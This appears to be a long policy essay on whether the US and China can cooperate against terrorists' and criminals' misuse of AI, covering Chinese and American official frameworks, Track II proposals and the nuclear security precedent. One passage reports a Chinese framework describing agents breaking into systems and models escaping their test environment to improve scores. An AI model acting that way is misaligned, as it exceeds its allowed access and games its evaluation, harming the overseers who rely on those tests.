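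Kimmel's survey supports that reading. He asked veterans of official US–China dialogues and participants in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Of the four topics with the highest combined scores, three concerned misuse (weapons of mass destruction and explosives, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors). The other was renewed talks on nuclear risk.

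On feasibility alone, the veterans were much more sceptical. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The software topic may have done well because it would protect both countries from criminals without requiring them to agree on who the criminals are. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly everything, but they have chosen to spend their time on such talks and have seen fewer of them fail than the veterans have.

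The Shenzhen meeting in November also counts against the claim that misuse is the easiest subject to agree on. Trump and Xi reached an understanding there on human control of military AI, according to Bessent in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters interviews with people briefed on the preparations, who said misuse was still a subject for other planned talks. So the supposedly harder subject progressed first. One explanation is that a leader can endorse human control without anyone having to act on it immediately, while keeping a model from terrorists means changing what companies build and whom they serve. The two governments may find it easy to agree that preventing misuse matters, but hard to go any further.

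### Objections and replies

Washington and Beijing can both want to deny these capabilities to non-state actors without finding it equally urgent. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience in October that the two governments see the risks differently. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he preferred to work on standards and principles for now. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* says the two sides have different priorities, politics and business models. In 2024 The Diplomat wrote that American officials worried about disinformation in elections, and it assumed that Chinese officials worried about keeping control of their population.

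Supporters answer that each side needs only to gain something, and that Beijing's concern is real. Edelman says Chinese participants are among those who have told him they worry about AI and biology. This is a fair argument for cooperating, but it doesn't settle what each government would have to concede. The government in less of a hurry can ask for concessions in return for cooperating. Xiao suggests talks would go better if neither side imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just beforehand. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

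Warning the other government about a terrorist's use of AI can reveal how the sender knew. It might expose an informant, a surveillance method or a weakness in a model that the other side's spies could exploit. Broader talks carry a similar risk. Former officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which is also a reason for Beijing to be cautious about joining them.

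Chan proposes "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Information this safe to share may be of little use to the recipient. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) addresses the related problem of discussing security without passing on technology, and cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which are locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

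A better reply is that a shared floor needs far less secret information than a system of warnings does. A company can make its model refuse a wider range of dangerous requests without telling anyone which terrorist prompted the change. Outsiders can also check part of the result, because anyone with an account can test what a public model refuses. Inspectors could find out whether a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent even though, as Sullivan rightly says, they cannot count algorithms as they count missiles or discover everything an algorithm can do.

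Each government may prefer to free-ride and let the other bear the cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tightening its safeguards would cost Country B 6 units and spare each country 4 units of expected damage. Together they would gain 2 units, but B alone would lose 2, so it waits or asks Country A to pay.

Kimmel describes a vocal camp in Washington that expects Beijing to give up very little and use long negotiations to keep things as they are. He thinks either government might be tempted to hold talks that lead nowhere in order to look responsible. The usual reply is that a country with weak safeguards endangers its own people too. Qi writes that preventing such harm is not a concession to a rival, and China Daily has quoted an expert named Teng who calls cooperation "responsible self-protection".

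The strength of that answer depends on how much danger B sees to itself. If tightening would spare B 7 units of damage instead of 4, B would gain by acting alone. If B thinks terrorists will mostly attack A, it will keep waiting. Free-riding is therefore most likely when the two governments also disagree about urgency.

**Tolerated groups.** A government may tolerate some groups that it could stop, especially those that mainly trouble its rival. Qi makes a related point, that the state and non-state worlds are not insulated from each other, but he has in mind companies and researchers that operate between them. A 2015 deal between China and the United States is a discouraging precedent. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, and notes that neither side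 trusts the other to judge intent.

The argument that both governments gain is convincing for a contagious pathogen, because nobody can be sure it will stay in the rival's country. It is weaker for hacking and fraud, because a gang can choose its victims by nationality and a government can ignore gangs that target only its rival. A common standard for models would avoid some of this trouble. A chatbot that refuses to write ransomware refuses everyone, so the two governments would not need anything like an agreed list of enemies unless they began to exchange names.

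**Acting alone.** Each country can strengthen its own safeguards without waiting for a summit, but the worked example shows why this might achieve nothing for the stricter country. That example assumed that every malicious user shops around. Suppose instead that half of 1,000 such users always stay with A's models, perhaps out of habit, while the other half choose the laxest available. At the original success rates of 1% for A and 10% for B, 55 of them succeed. If A tightens to 0.1%, about 50 still do. If A stays at 1% and B comes down to that shared floor, only 10 succeed.

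So a country does some good by acting alone, and far more if it is the laxer of the two. An agreement is useful mainly if it gives the laxer country a reason to act, either by assuring its companies that their competitors will face the same standard or by making the work cheaper. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two countries exchange methods of testing models for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, which is one way to make the work cheaper.

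## What Chinese and American official documents say about the danger

Chinese officials were writing about terrorists' misuse of AI well before Bessent raised the subject in May 2026. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called on countries to act together against the 恶用滥用 (malicious use and abuse) of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. American officials could have quoted that passage to Beijing.

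So Beijing has expressed this shared interest itself. But its statement is a single clause in a short diplomatic text that also covers national sovereignty, equal access to technology and the role of the United Nations, and it places no obligation on any company. Later Chinese documents are more detailed and show more clearly how Beijing's concern about terrorists compares with its other worries.

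### The first two frameworks

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned the Initiative into a list of risks and countermeasures called the AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee released the first version on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from SESEC, a European standards project in China. The framework sorts the dangers of using AI into four domains (networks, the real world, cognition and ethics), as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners explains in its summary, *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

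Terrorism appeared under real-world risks, in a list of crimes that AI might make easier: 涉恐、涉暴、涉赌、涉毒 (those involving terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs). The list treated terrorism as a police matter, alongside crimes such as gambling. A separate entry covered the danger that AI would help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, or help attackers find software flaws. That is very close to what American developers mean by "uplift", but the entry did not connect it to terrorists.

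They made the connection a year later, in version 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The drafters reasoned that developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while they answer. They warned, in a passage that China Daily quoted in English, that without effective controls "extremists or terrorists" could learn from such systems how the weapons work, and might go on to build and use them.

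This is the clearest Chinese official statement of the danger that Chan and his colleagues want the two governments to work on. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count the coverage of misuse involving these weapons among the changes that made version 2.0 a significant advance on the first. The drafters proposed keeping sensitive data out of training. This helps with open-weight models, because a user who removes the safeguards still can't recover what the model never learned. But it does little about the drafters' other worry, because a model that can look things up may find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

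Version 2.0 still covered many risks besides terrorism. The drafters added AI's effects on jobs, and Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering.

The other documents of 2025 were less direct about non-state actors. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Beijing published that July, proposed sharing information on AI threats and tracing how people use AI services in order to prevent misuse. Both measures would be useful against criminals. A later government white paper on arms control covers the combination of AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that combination. The white paper has more authority than a standards committee's guidance, and it also calls for efforts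 to "mitigate proliferation risks" from AI, though proliferation could equally mean weapons reaching terrorists or other states.

### Version 3.0

TC260 published the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, six days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the work, and research institutes and companies helped.

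TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes 防范滥用恶用 (guarding against abuse and malicious use) in one of its five governing principles. The same sentence ends with the aim of keeping AI 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control). Chinese drafters evidently think the two aims belong together, so Xi's later phrase in Shenzhen may have covered more than it seems to in English, though nothing in the reported accounts shows that he had terrorists in mind.

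The Chinese document describes 网络攻击能力扩散 (the spread of the ability to attack networks). It says an attacker can now tell AI in everyday language to carry out a complex attack, or build a cyberweapon that acts by itself and pass it on to others. The document uses only the word 攻击者 (attacker), which could mean a gang or an intelligence service.

A separate entry covers attacks that nobody ordered, in which an AI agent breaks into a system while pursuing a legitimate goal. The document also mentions models that escaped their test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. It does not name a company, but the description resembles the Hugging Face incident.

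Agents feature prominently in this version. Wen Yuheng, a law professor who explained it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the drafters paid closer attention to agents because models had moved from answering questions to performing tasks. Beijing and Washington thus turned their attention towards agents in the same months.

The Chinese document also lists American policy as a risk, saying that 个别国家 (certain countries) use export controls and other "unilateral coercive measures" to cut off the supply of chips and software. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, calls this clause the most notable in the document. It also finds that "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and content that threatens the state's ideological security appear on the Chinese list but not in American documents.

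### Three words for misuse

Framework 3.0 refers to the risk of 误用、滥用、恶用 when people apply AI. The first word (*wuyong*) means using something wrongly, perhaps by mistake. The second (*lanyong*) means abuse or excessive use, and the third (*eyong*) means use with bad intent. Only the third clearly matches what Bessent's protocol needed, a term for someone setting out to do harm. Framework 3.0's application risks also include robots that injure people because a sensor failed, which involves no bad intent.

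Officials use "misuse" and "malicious use" just as broadly. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, of China's internet regulator, listed them together as the fourth of five security challenges from AI, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. The part of her remarks that seems to correspond to this challenge covers illegal content, biology and lost jobs. On biology, she said that AI had made it easier to enter fields such as genetics, but the danger she described was that researchers would break ethical rules, and as reported she did not mention weapons.

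Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used *lanyong* in another sense in a magazine article that HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises. The first of his six risks was hostile forces that abuse AI to mass-produce political rumours and threaten the security of China's political system. The second was cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as his examples. The others were leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, strain on social governance and the changing character of war. Terrorists do not have their own entry. Chen's job is counter-espionage and political security, so he would naturally put those first, and the government as a whole may rank the risks differently.

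On 15 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was improving its laws and rules to prevent abuse and malicious use (防范滥用恶用), and pointed to the framework published the day before. His reply, as carried in TMTPost's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？*, didn't mention biological weapons. Most of it dealt with the reporter's other question, about American calls to slow AI development, but he could still have cited the passage on terrorists from 2.0.

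### What binds Chinese companies

Framework 3.0 is 指引性的文件 (a guiding document), not a compulsory law, as the presenter put it in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen, the guest, called it a 标尺 (measuring stick) that regulators can hold up against a company. A Chinese developer that ignored it would therefore be taking some risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator did not rush to issue more binding rules and used the yearly updates to keep its influence.

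The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of 2023 bind companies and treat terrorism mainly as a kind of speech. They forbid services to produce content 宣扬恐怖主义、极端主义 (promoting terrorism or extremism), in the same list that bans subverting the state, harming the national image and pornography. A chatbot that praised a bombing would plainly break this rule, but neutral instructions for building the bomb would have to fall under the catch-all for other content that the law prohibits.

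Another duty in the measures is more useful against criminals. A provider that finds a customer using its service for illegal activity must take steps such as warning or banning the customer, keep records, and report the matter to the authorities. China's Criminal Law punishes people who break into computer systems or supply tools for doing so, whether or not they use AI.

Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that whether these duties apply depends mainly on whether a company offers its service to the public in mainland China, and that merely releasing a model's weights may not clearly count. A militant abroad who downloads a Chinese model may therefore be using one that the binding rules never covered.

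A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August that Beijing was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agents, Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports.

### The American documents

American officials have written about fewer kinds of danger than Chinese officials have, but they have been more specific about weapons. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make pathogens. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which later helped test Kimi K3, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Including explosives is sensible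 because Boko Haram has used chatbots for help with them.

The plan is a programme for federal agencies and does not itself require developers to have their models tested. It also covers more than non-state actors. It describes the dangers in American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon possess, and it seeks to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. A test for biological weapons risks can therefore help prevent non-state misuse, which is common ground with Beijing, and also help Washington anticipate its adversaries' capabilities, which is not.

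The centre and its British counterpart now regard a major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

Washington is also interested in what models say about politics. The Action Plan treated Chinese control of content as a problem, calling for research into whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It also called for the government's guidance on AI risk to drop its references to misinformation, which is close to what the Chinese call a content risk.

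### Where the two lists meet

Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", Outlook India reports. The official documents mostly support his view on weapons and hacking, but much less so on other risks.

| Subject | Chinese documents | American documents |
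|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | A risk; Framework 2.0 names terrorists as possible users | A risk; the Action Plan refers to malicious actors and foreign adversaries |
| Cyberattacks with AI | A risk, from people and from agents acting alone | A risk that the centre tests for |
| Politically harmful content | A risk, and the subject of binding rules | Misinformation removed from risk guidance; Chinese censorship a concern |
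| Export controls on chips | A risk to China's supply | A tool for protecting the American lead |
| The other country's models | Chen names two American ones as a danger | The Action Plan calls for studies of Chinese ones |

OhmyNews says that Americans fear technology escaping from people, while Beijing fears it escaping from the order of state and society. This oversimplifies the difference, because China's 3.0 also discusses runaway agents at length, but it does explain why the Chinese list is so much longer.

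The vocabulary could cause trouble even where the lists overlap. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) gives Guo's promise to guard against 滥用恶用 as "abuse and misuse", which loses the malicious intent of 恶用. In American discussions, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer stop an AI system. The Chinese drafters use 失控 in that sense too, but in 2.0 they also applied it to weapons knowledge that gets into the wrong hands. And 安全 means both safety and security, so an interruption in the supply of chips can be an AI 安全 risk in Chinese, though few Americans would call it a safety problem.

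Both governments could therefore sign a promise to "prevent the misuse of AI" and mean different things by it. Beijing could cite the promise to justify removing political rumours, and Washington could say it had never agreed to that. A promise that named specific acts, such as helping someone to culture a dangerous virus or hack into a bank, would be harder to reinterpret.

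## What the unofficial dialogues propose

Scholars from the two countries have been working on this problem of vocabulary since October 2019, when Brookings and CISS, the Tsinghua centre, began their Track II dialogue on AI and national security. By June 2026 they had met 14 times, and each side had published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

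Several of the Americans have served in government. Hass helped run Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015, and Edelman advised the White House on technology. Xiao takes part for Tsinghua. None of them can commit a government to anything, which Edelman regards as an advantage. In his conversation with Hass, he said that the participants explore ideas rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability". Another reason for the dialogue, he said, is that officials don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study.

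The 2026 essays on non-state actors grew out of remarks by Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, at the latest round of dialogue at the time. Chan built on those remarks without saying which ideas were Kahl's, and O'Hanlon, Qi and Zheng replied to Chan. Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safeguards for AI models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency channels.

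### Common safeguards

Chan proposes guidelines for what publicly available models may do. The two governments would agree on a list of high-risk uses in hacking, chemistry and biology, and companies in both countries would restrict their models' answers to match. Users would then be less able to get around one country's restrictions by switching to the other's models.

The governments would exchange very little secret information, but they would have to agree on which requests models should refuse, which is much harder for hacking than for nerve agents. A bank's security team and a gang of thieves may both ask a model to find the flaws in the bank's software. If the model refuses everyone, the bank is worse protected. To help only the security team, the AI company has to know who its customer is, so a list of forbidden answers isn't enough.

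They would also have to decide how detailed to make the list. If an entry were just "no help with biological weapons", each company would decide for itself what counts as help. Examples of questions filters should catch would be more useful to the companies, but would also show the other country's intelligence services what the filters miss.

The guidelines might not cover tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), which Chan considers especially risky. University laboratories develop many of these tools, and rules written with commercial chatbots in mind may not apply to those laboratories.

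Companies would also need a reason to comply. Neither China's Framework 3.0 nor the American AI Action Plan binds developers, so joint guidelines would be voluntary unless the governments wrote them into law. Qi suggests starting more modestly, with each country adopting its own baseline in parallel. The two countries would not have to negotiate a joint text, but each would have to find out for itself how strict the other's baseline was.

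### Warnings about malicious users

Chan's second proposal is that the two countries tell each other about people who have tried to use AI for attacks. They could share the type of activity, sample prompts and answers, patterns of behaviour, the likely aim, and possibly the identity of the person or group. Government agencies and industry groups on both sides would use this information to prepare for similar attempts and spot activity that crosses borders.

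Suppose an American company bans a customer who has spent a week asking, in slightly different words each time, how to grow a bacterium that produces a toxin. It sends the pattern and a few of the questions to a Chinese company. The Chinese company searches its own records, finds that somebody began asking the same things the day after the ban, and closes that account too, without either company sharing a customer's name.

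Sharing names would be much riskier, because the two governments disagree about who counts as a terrorist, and a name from an American company could end up with the Chinese police. Sharing prompts carries a different risk, because a prompt that got past a model's safeguards may well do so again, and American companies would be giving such prompts to Chinese competitors. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their products in China.

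Chan notes that the two countries have shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before. Sharing patterns of behaviour is probably the best place to start, because they can be useful without identifying anyone. But no company can warn about what someone does with an open-weight model on his own computer.

### A spoofed attack and the emergency channel

Third, Chan proposes formal and informal emergency channels, which officials would also use in quiet periods to discuss new risks. His main example is spoofing, in which a non-state actor attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from another.

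In a hypothetical attack, a gang's AI agents begin shutting down pumps at an Ohio water utility. The gang wants a ransom and wants the Americans to blame Beijing. It has rented servers in Chengdu, runs its agents on a Chinese open-weight model and has left comments in Chinese in the code. An hour later, American investigators trace the traffic to Chengdu, and officials in Washington start to wonder whether the attack is the beginning of something larger.

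An American duty officer uses the channel to send Beijing the addresses of the servers, and asks his Chinese counterpart to switch them off and preserve their records. This reveals little, since the gang already knows which servers it rented. The Chinese official has to find the company that owns the servers, get the customer's records and pass on what they show, perhaps a series of logins from a third country. The attack stops, and Washington has evidence that its own investigators can check.

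A denial alone would have been worth very little, because Beijing would deny the attack whether or not it was responsible. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

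An example with invented numbers shows how much Beijing's reply could change Washington's suspicion. Say Washington is at first 60% sure that Beijing is behind the attack. It thinks there is only a 10% chance that a guilty Beijing would switch off the servers and hand over genuine records, because this would wreck its own operation. It thinks there is only a 50% chance that an innocent Beijing would do so, because officials might not find the right company quickly enough. Washington's suspicion would then fall to 23% if Beijing helped and rise to 73% if it didn't.

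Now suppose the two sides have rehearsed, and Washington expects an innocent Beijing to help 90% of the time. Help then lowers Washington's suspicion to 14%, but silence raises it to 93%. Practice therefore makes the channel more reassuring when it works, but also makes a failure more dangerous, even if the only cause is that a server company didn't answer the phone. The two sides would need an agreed way to say they were still investigating, and some idea of how long that answer would be acceptable.

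Experts in both countries have described what such a channel would require. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun likewise suggested naming the responsible departments and clarifying which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for contacting the other side.

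In the Ohio case, though, the company with the crucial records rents out servers and may not be an AI company, so Triolo's reporting rule might not cover it.

The threshold for a call could also be a problem. Chan told VOA that he expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. A few stopped pumps might not qualify at first, although a call is most useful before anyone has retaliated. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

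### Replies to Chan

Qi thinks cooperation is feasible if it deals with specific problems rather than political values and proceeds in small steps that can build trust. Besides the parallel baselines, he would begin with limited exchanges between regulators and research institutes, and with joint Track II discussions of imagined crises. The Ohio attack would suit such a discussion because participants could work out who would need to call whom without revealing anything about a real case.

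He also doubts that governments can manage this risk through commitments to each other, because companies, researchers and individual developers work across the line between state and non-state. He would involve them directly, and cites global public health, where laboratories, international organisations and private companies help detect outbreaks. He admits that this model does not transfer directly to AI. Hass and Edelman discussed a similar difficulty in Geneva, where Edelman pointed out that "intergovernmental" generally means companies are not invited, although AI was developed mostly by private companies.

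This is a fair criticism of a channel that connects only officials. In the Ohio case, the utility would see the attack first, and the server company would have the best evidence of who was behind it.

Qi also thinks the worst risks come from combinations, for instance when someone with a biological design tool can also use a poorly supervised laboratory and get materials from abroad. If he is right, better supervision of laboratories might prevent more harm than more work on what chatbots refuse.

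Zheng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient", because AI is cheap, easy to copy and already widespread. The worked example of safety arbitrage supports him, because the benefit of a shared floor disappears once a user has a third source of models. Zheng proposes that the two governments start with official talks devoted to non-state actors, agree on some bilateral "red lines", and then take them to regional forums and the United Nations. He wants two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to address misuse by non-state actors explicitly.

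Trump is an obvious obstacle to the last step. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He might still accept a short list of things that no model should help anyone do, particularly if he negotiated it with Xi himself. He would be much less likely to accept a UN body that supervised the list.

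O'Hanlon has doubts about verification. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear sites easier to watch, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggests screening people who want advanced equipment for making DNA. He also suggests "societal verification" of leading scientists, which in arms control means relying on colleagues and other citizens to notice and report violations. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, went further, telling Fox News that it would be impossible to check whether China kept any promise on AI, the Associated Press reported.

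Sacks was responding to proposals to slow down the most advanced AI. He overstates the problem if he means promises about public chatbots, which outsiders can test. He and O'Hanlon are more convincing about what happens inside a laboratory or on a government's own computers.

O'Hanlon finds Chan's recommendations sensible but wonders whether they will be enough. He expects such efforts to succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and he ends by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan. This is a serious challenge to Chan, because the argument for starting with misuse is that the two governments can deal with it while they remain rivals. If they first have to settle their most dangerous dispute, misuse is one of the hardest subjects they could have chosen.

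### Other proposals

CISS researchers propose a broader agenda. In the June report, Xiao and colleagues include terrorists' use of AI among several shared risks, alongside deepfakes and loss of control. Xiao wants better channels for reporting major incidents and joint discussions about testing models. She is particularly worried that one government might mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. Chan wants an emergency channel for a similar reason, but Xiao's example doesn't require an attacker. Sun wants the two countries to develop a way of grading AI risks that other countries could also accept, and he rejects the idea of a "G2" that makes rules for everyone else.

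*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the official talks to a modest exchange of technical practice on hacking, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems. It cites the stalled Geneva meeting of 2024 as a reason for each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. The proposal deliberately leaves out export controls, access to American models and policy on open-source AI. These omissions would make the talks easier to hold, but an agreement about terrorists may depend most on open-source policy.

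The American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Chinese Arms Control and Disarmament Association put misuse first in a joint statement (NTI, 2026). They call on all countries to make a shared priority of stopping non-state actors from misusing modern biology. They also want technical guardrails for AI in biology, and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on the customers who place them. Unlike Chan's essay and the replies to it, this is a single text that both organisations signed. It shows that people from the two countries can agree on specific wording, at least about biology.

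Other Americans have gone to China to discuss a different risk, that advanced AI systems become too capable for people to oversee and correct. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April for this purpose. Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presented a method for spotting early signs of the problem, based on how intelligence agencies watch for a coming crisis. In September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discussed the planned incident line in *Before the first AI crisis* and called for "a habit of talking".

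Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, made a case for dialogue based more on American self-interest at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July. Chow reports that she called dialogue "self-preservation" for the United States because it shows where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives any Chinese official who reads it good reason to say less at the next meeting.

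| Who | What they ask for | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chan | Common safeguards, information on malicious users, emergency channels | Open-weight models; a way to check compliance |
| Zheng, in reply to Chan | Official talks on non-state actors, then red lines, then UN action | Who would enforce the red lines |
| Xiao and Sun | Incident channels, joint discussion of testing, shared grading of risks | Information about particular suspects |
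| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange of technical practice on hacking, weapons and reliability | Export controls, open-source policy, access to American models |
| NTI and its Chinese partner | Action against misuse of biology, AI guardrails, checks on DNA orders | Hacking; attacks with guns and explosives |
| Kelly, Beall and Elmgren | Structured dialogue on loss of control | Misuse by terrorists and criminals |
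| Chu | Continued talks, for insight into Chinese AI | Terrorists and criminals; specific measures |

Of these people, only Chan asks the two countries to tell each other about individual suspects. His request is also the most likely to involve secrets and disputes over who is a terrorist. Most of the others ask for discussion, testing or a line of communication, none of which requires the two governments to agree on who is an enemy.

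### Evidence of influence

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most direct claim of influence. They wrote in May that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024, but did not say how. Even if the dialogue did help bring about that meeting, which Hass called shambolic, more than four years of expert discussion had not given the officials a common plan.

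Some official ideas of 2026 resemble earlier unofficial ones. Chan had proposed an emergency channel before the governments announced one for AI incidents in September. He had also suggested that industry groups share information about attempted misuse, and The Jerusalem Post reported that American officials raised a similar idea for AI laboratories that month. Sun suggested in June that the two countries extend their promise about human control of nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne.

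The order of events is consistent with officials borrowing from scholars, but also with other explanations. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and the Hugging Face incident gave officials their own reason to want one. Bessent spoke of "non-state actors" within days of MacCarthy and Schonander's article, which mentions the Brookings essays. But the phrase is common in Washington, and Mythos had already alarmed his department.

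Chan wanted the channel for crises that might involve non-state actors, but the governments announced it for AI incidents in general. By the autumn, Chan too was using an accident as his example, so the scholars may have been following the governments at least as much as leading them.

Track 1.5 dialogues, which include officials as well as scholars, offer proposals a more direct route to government. The Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department held one in Beijing in August 2026, where about 40 people discussed AI among other subjects. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said in Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) that such meetings carry feasible proposals to decision-making departments. He gave no example of a proposal that a department had adopted.

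The deniability that Edelman values makes influence hard to trace. An official who takes an idea from a Track II meeting has every reason not to name the source, so the lack of public credit is only weak evidence that nobody listened. The terminology reports might provide a better test. As of early December, the two governments had still not said publicly what counts as an AI incident. If they eventually adopt a definition that closely follows one the scholars already worked out, that will be fairly good evidence that someone in government read their work.

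## Securing nuclear material against terrorists

The scholars' proposals for AI are largely untried, but American and Chinese scientists have already spent years keeping nuclear material from terrorists. They improved its protection in China, set up a training centre near Beijing and removed weapons-usable uranium from Ghana and Nigeria. This precedent is encouraging, but how far it applies to AI depends on how much AI resembles nuclear material.

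### The laboratories and the Cox Report

In October 1994 Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's warheads, with four colleagues. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that his hosts were interested in basic physics and weapons safety. The State Department limited the first projects to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Most of Washington worried about Chinese spying.

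Workshops began in 1996. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to protect nuclear material with a single system that combined physical barriers, control over who handles the material, and records that would reveal a loss.

Each side also learned about the other's weapons programme. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of Los Alamos, had walked through the tunnels at China's nuclear test site and, with his hosts' permission, brought rock samples home for the laboratory to analyse. According to Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what American visitors learned about the site later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely. Both sides therefore had some reason to suspect that such exchanges double as intelligence work.

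In 1999 a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads, and partly blamed the laboratory exchanges. An official panel agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but also pointed to the value of scientific contacts for safety and nonproliferation. The exchanges still ended, although Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist, doubted that any spying was connected to them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017).

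Beijing later said it would resume cooperation only if Washington stated in writing that their past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The American official in charge told Hecker that the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, explained to Hecker that Beijing would not drop the demand because many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report and snickered at the scientists who built the country's bomb. Even the scientists' family and friends seemed to believe the accusations.

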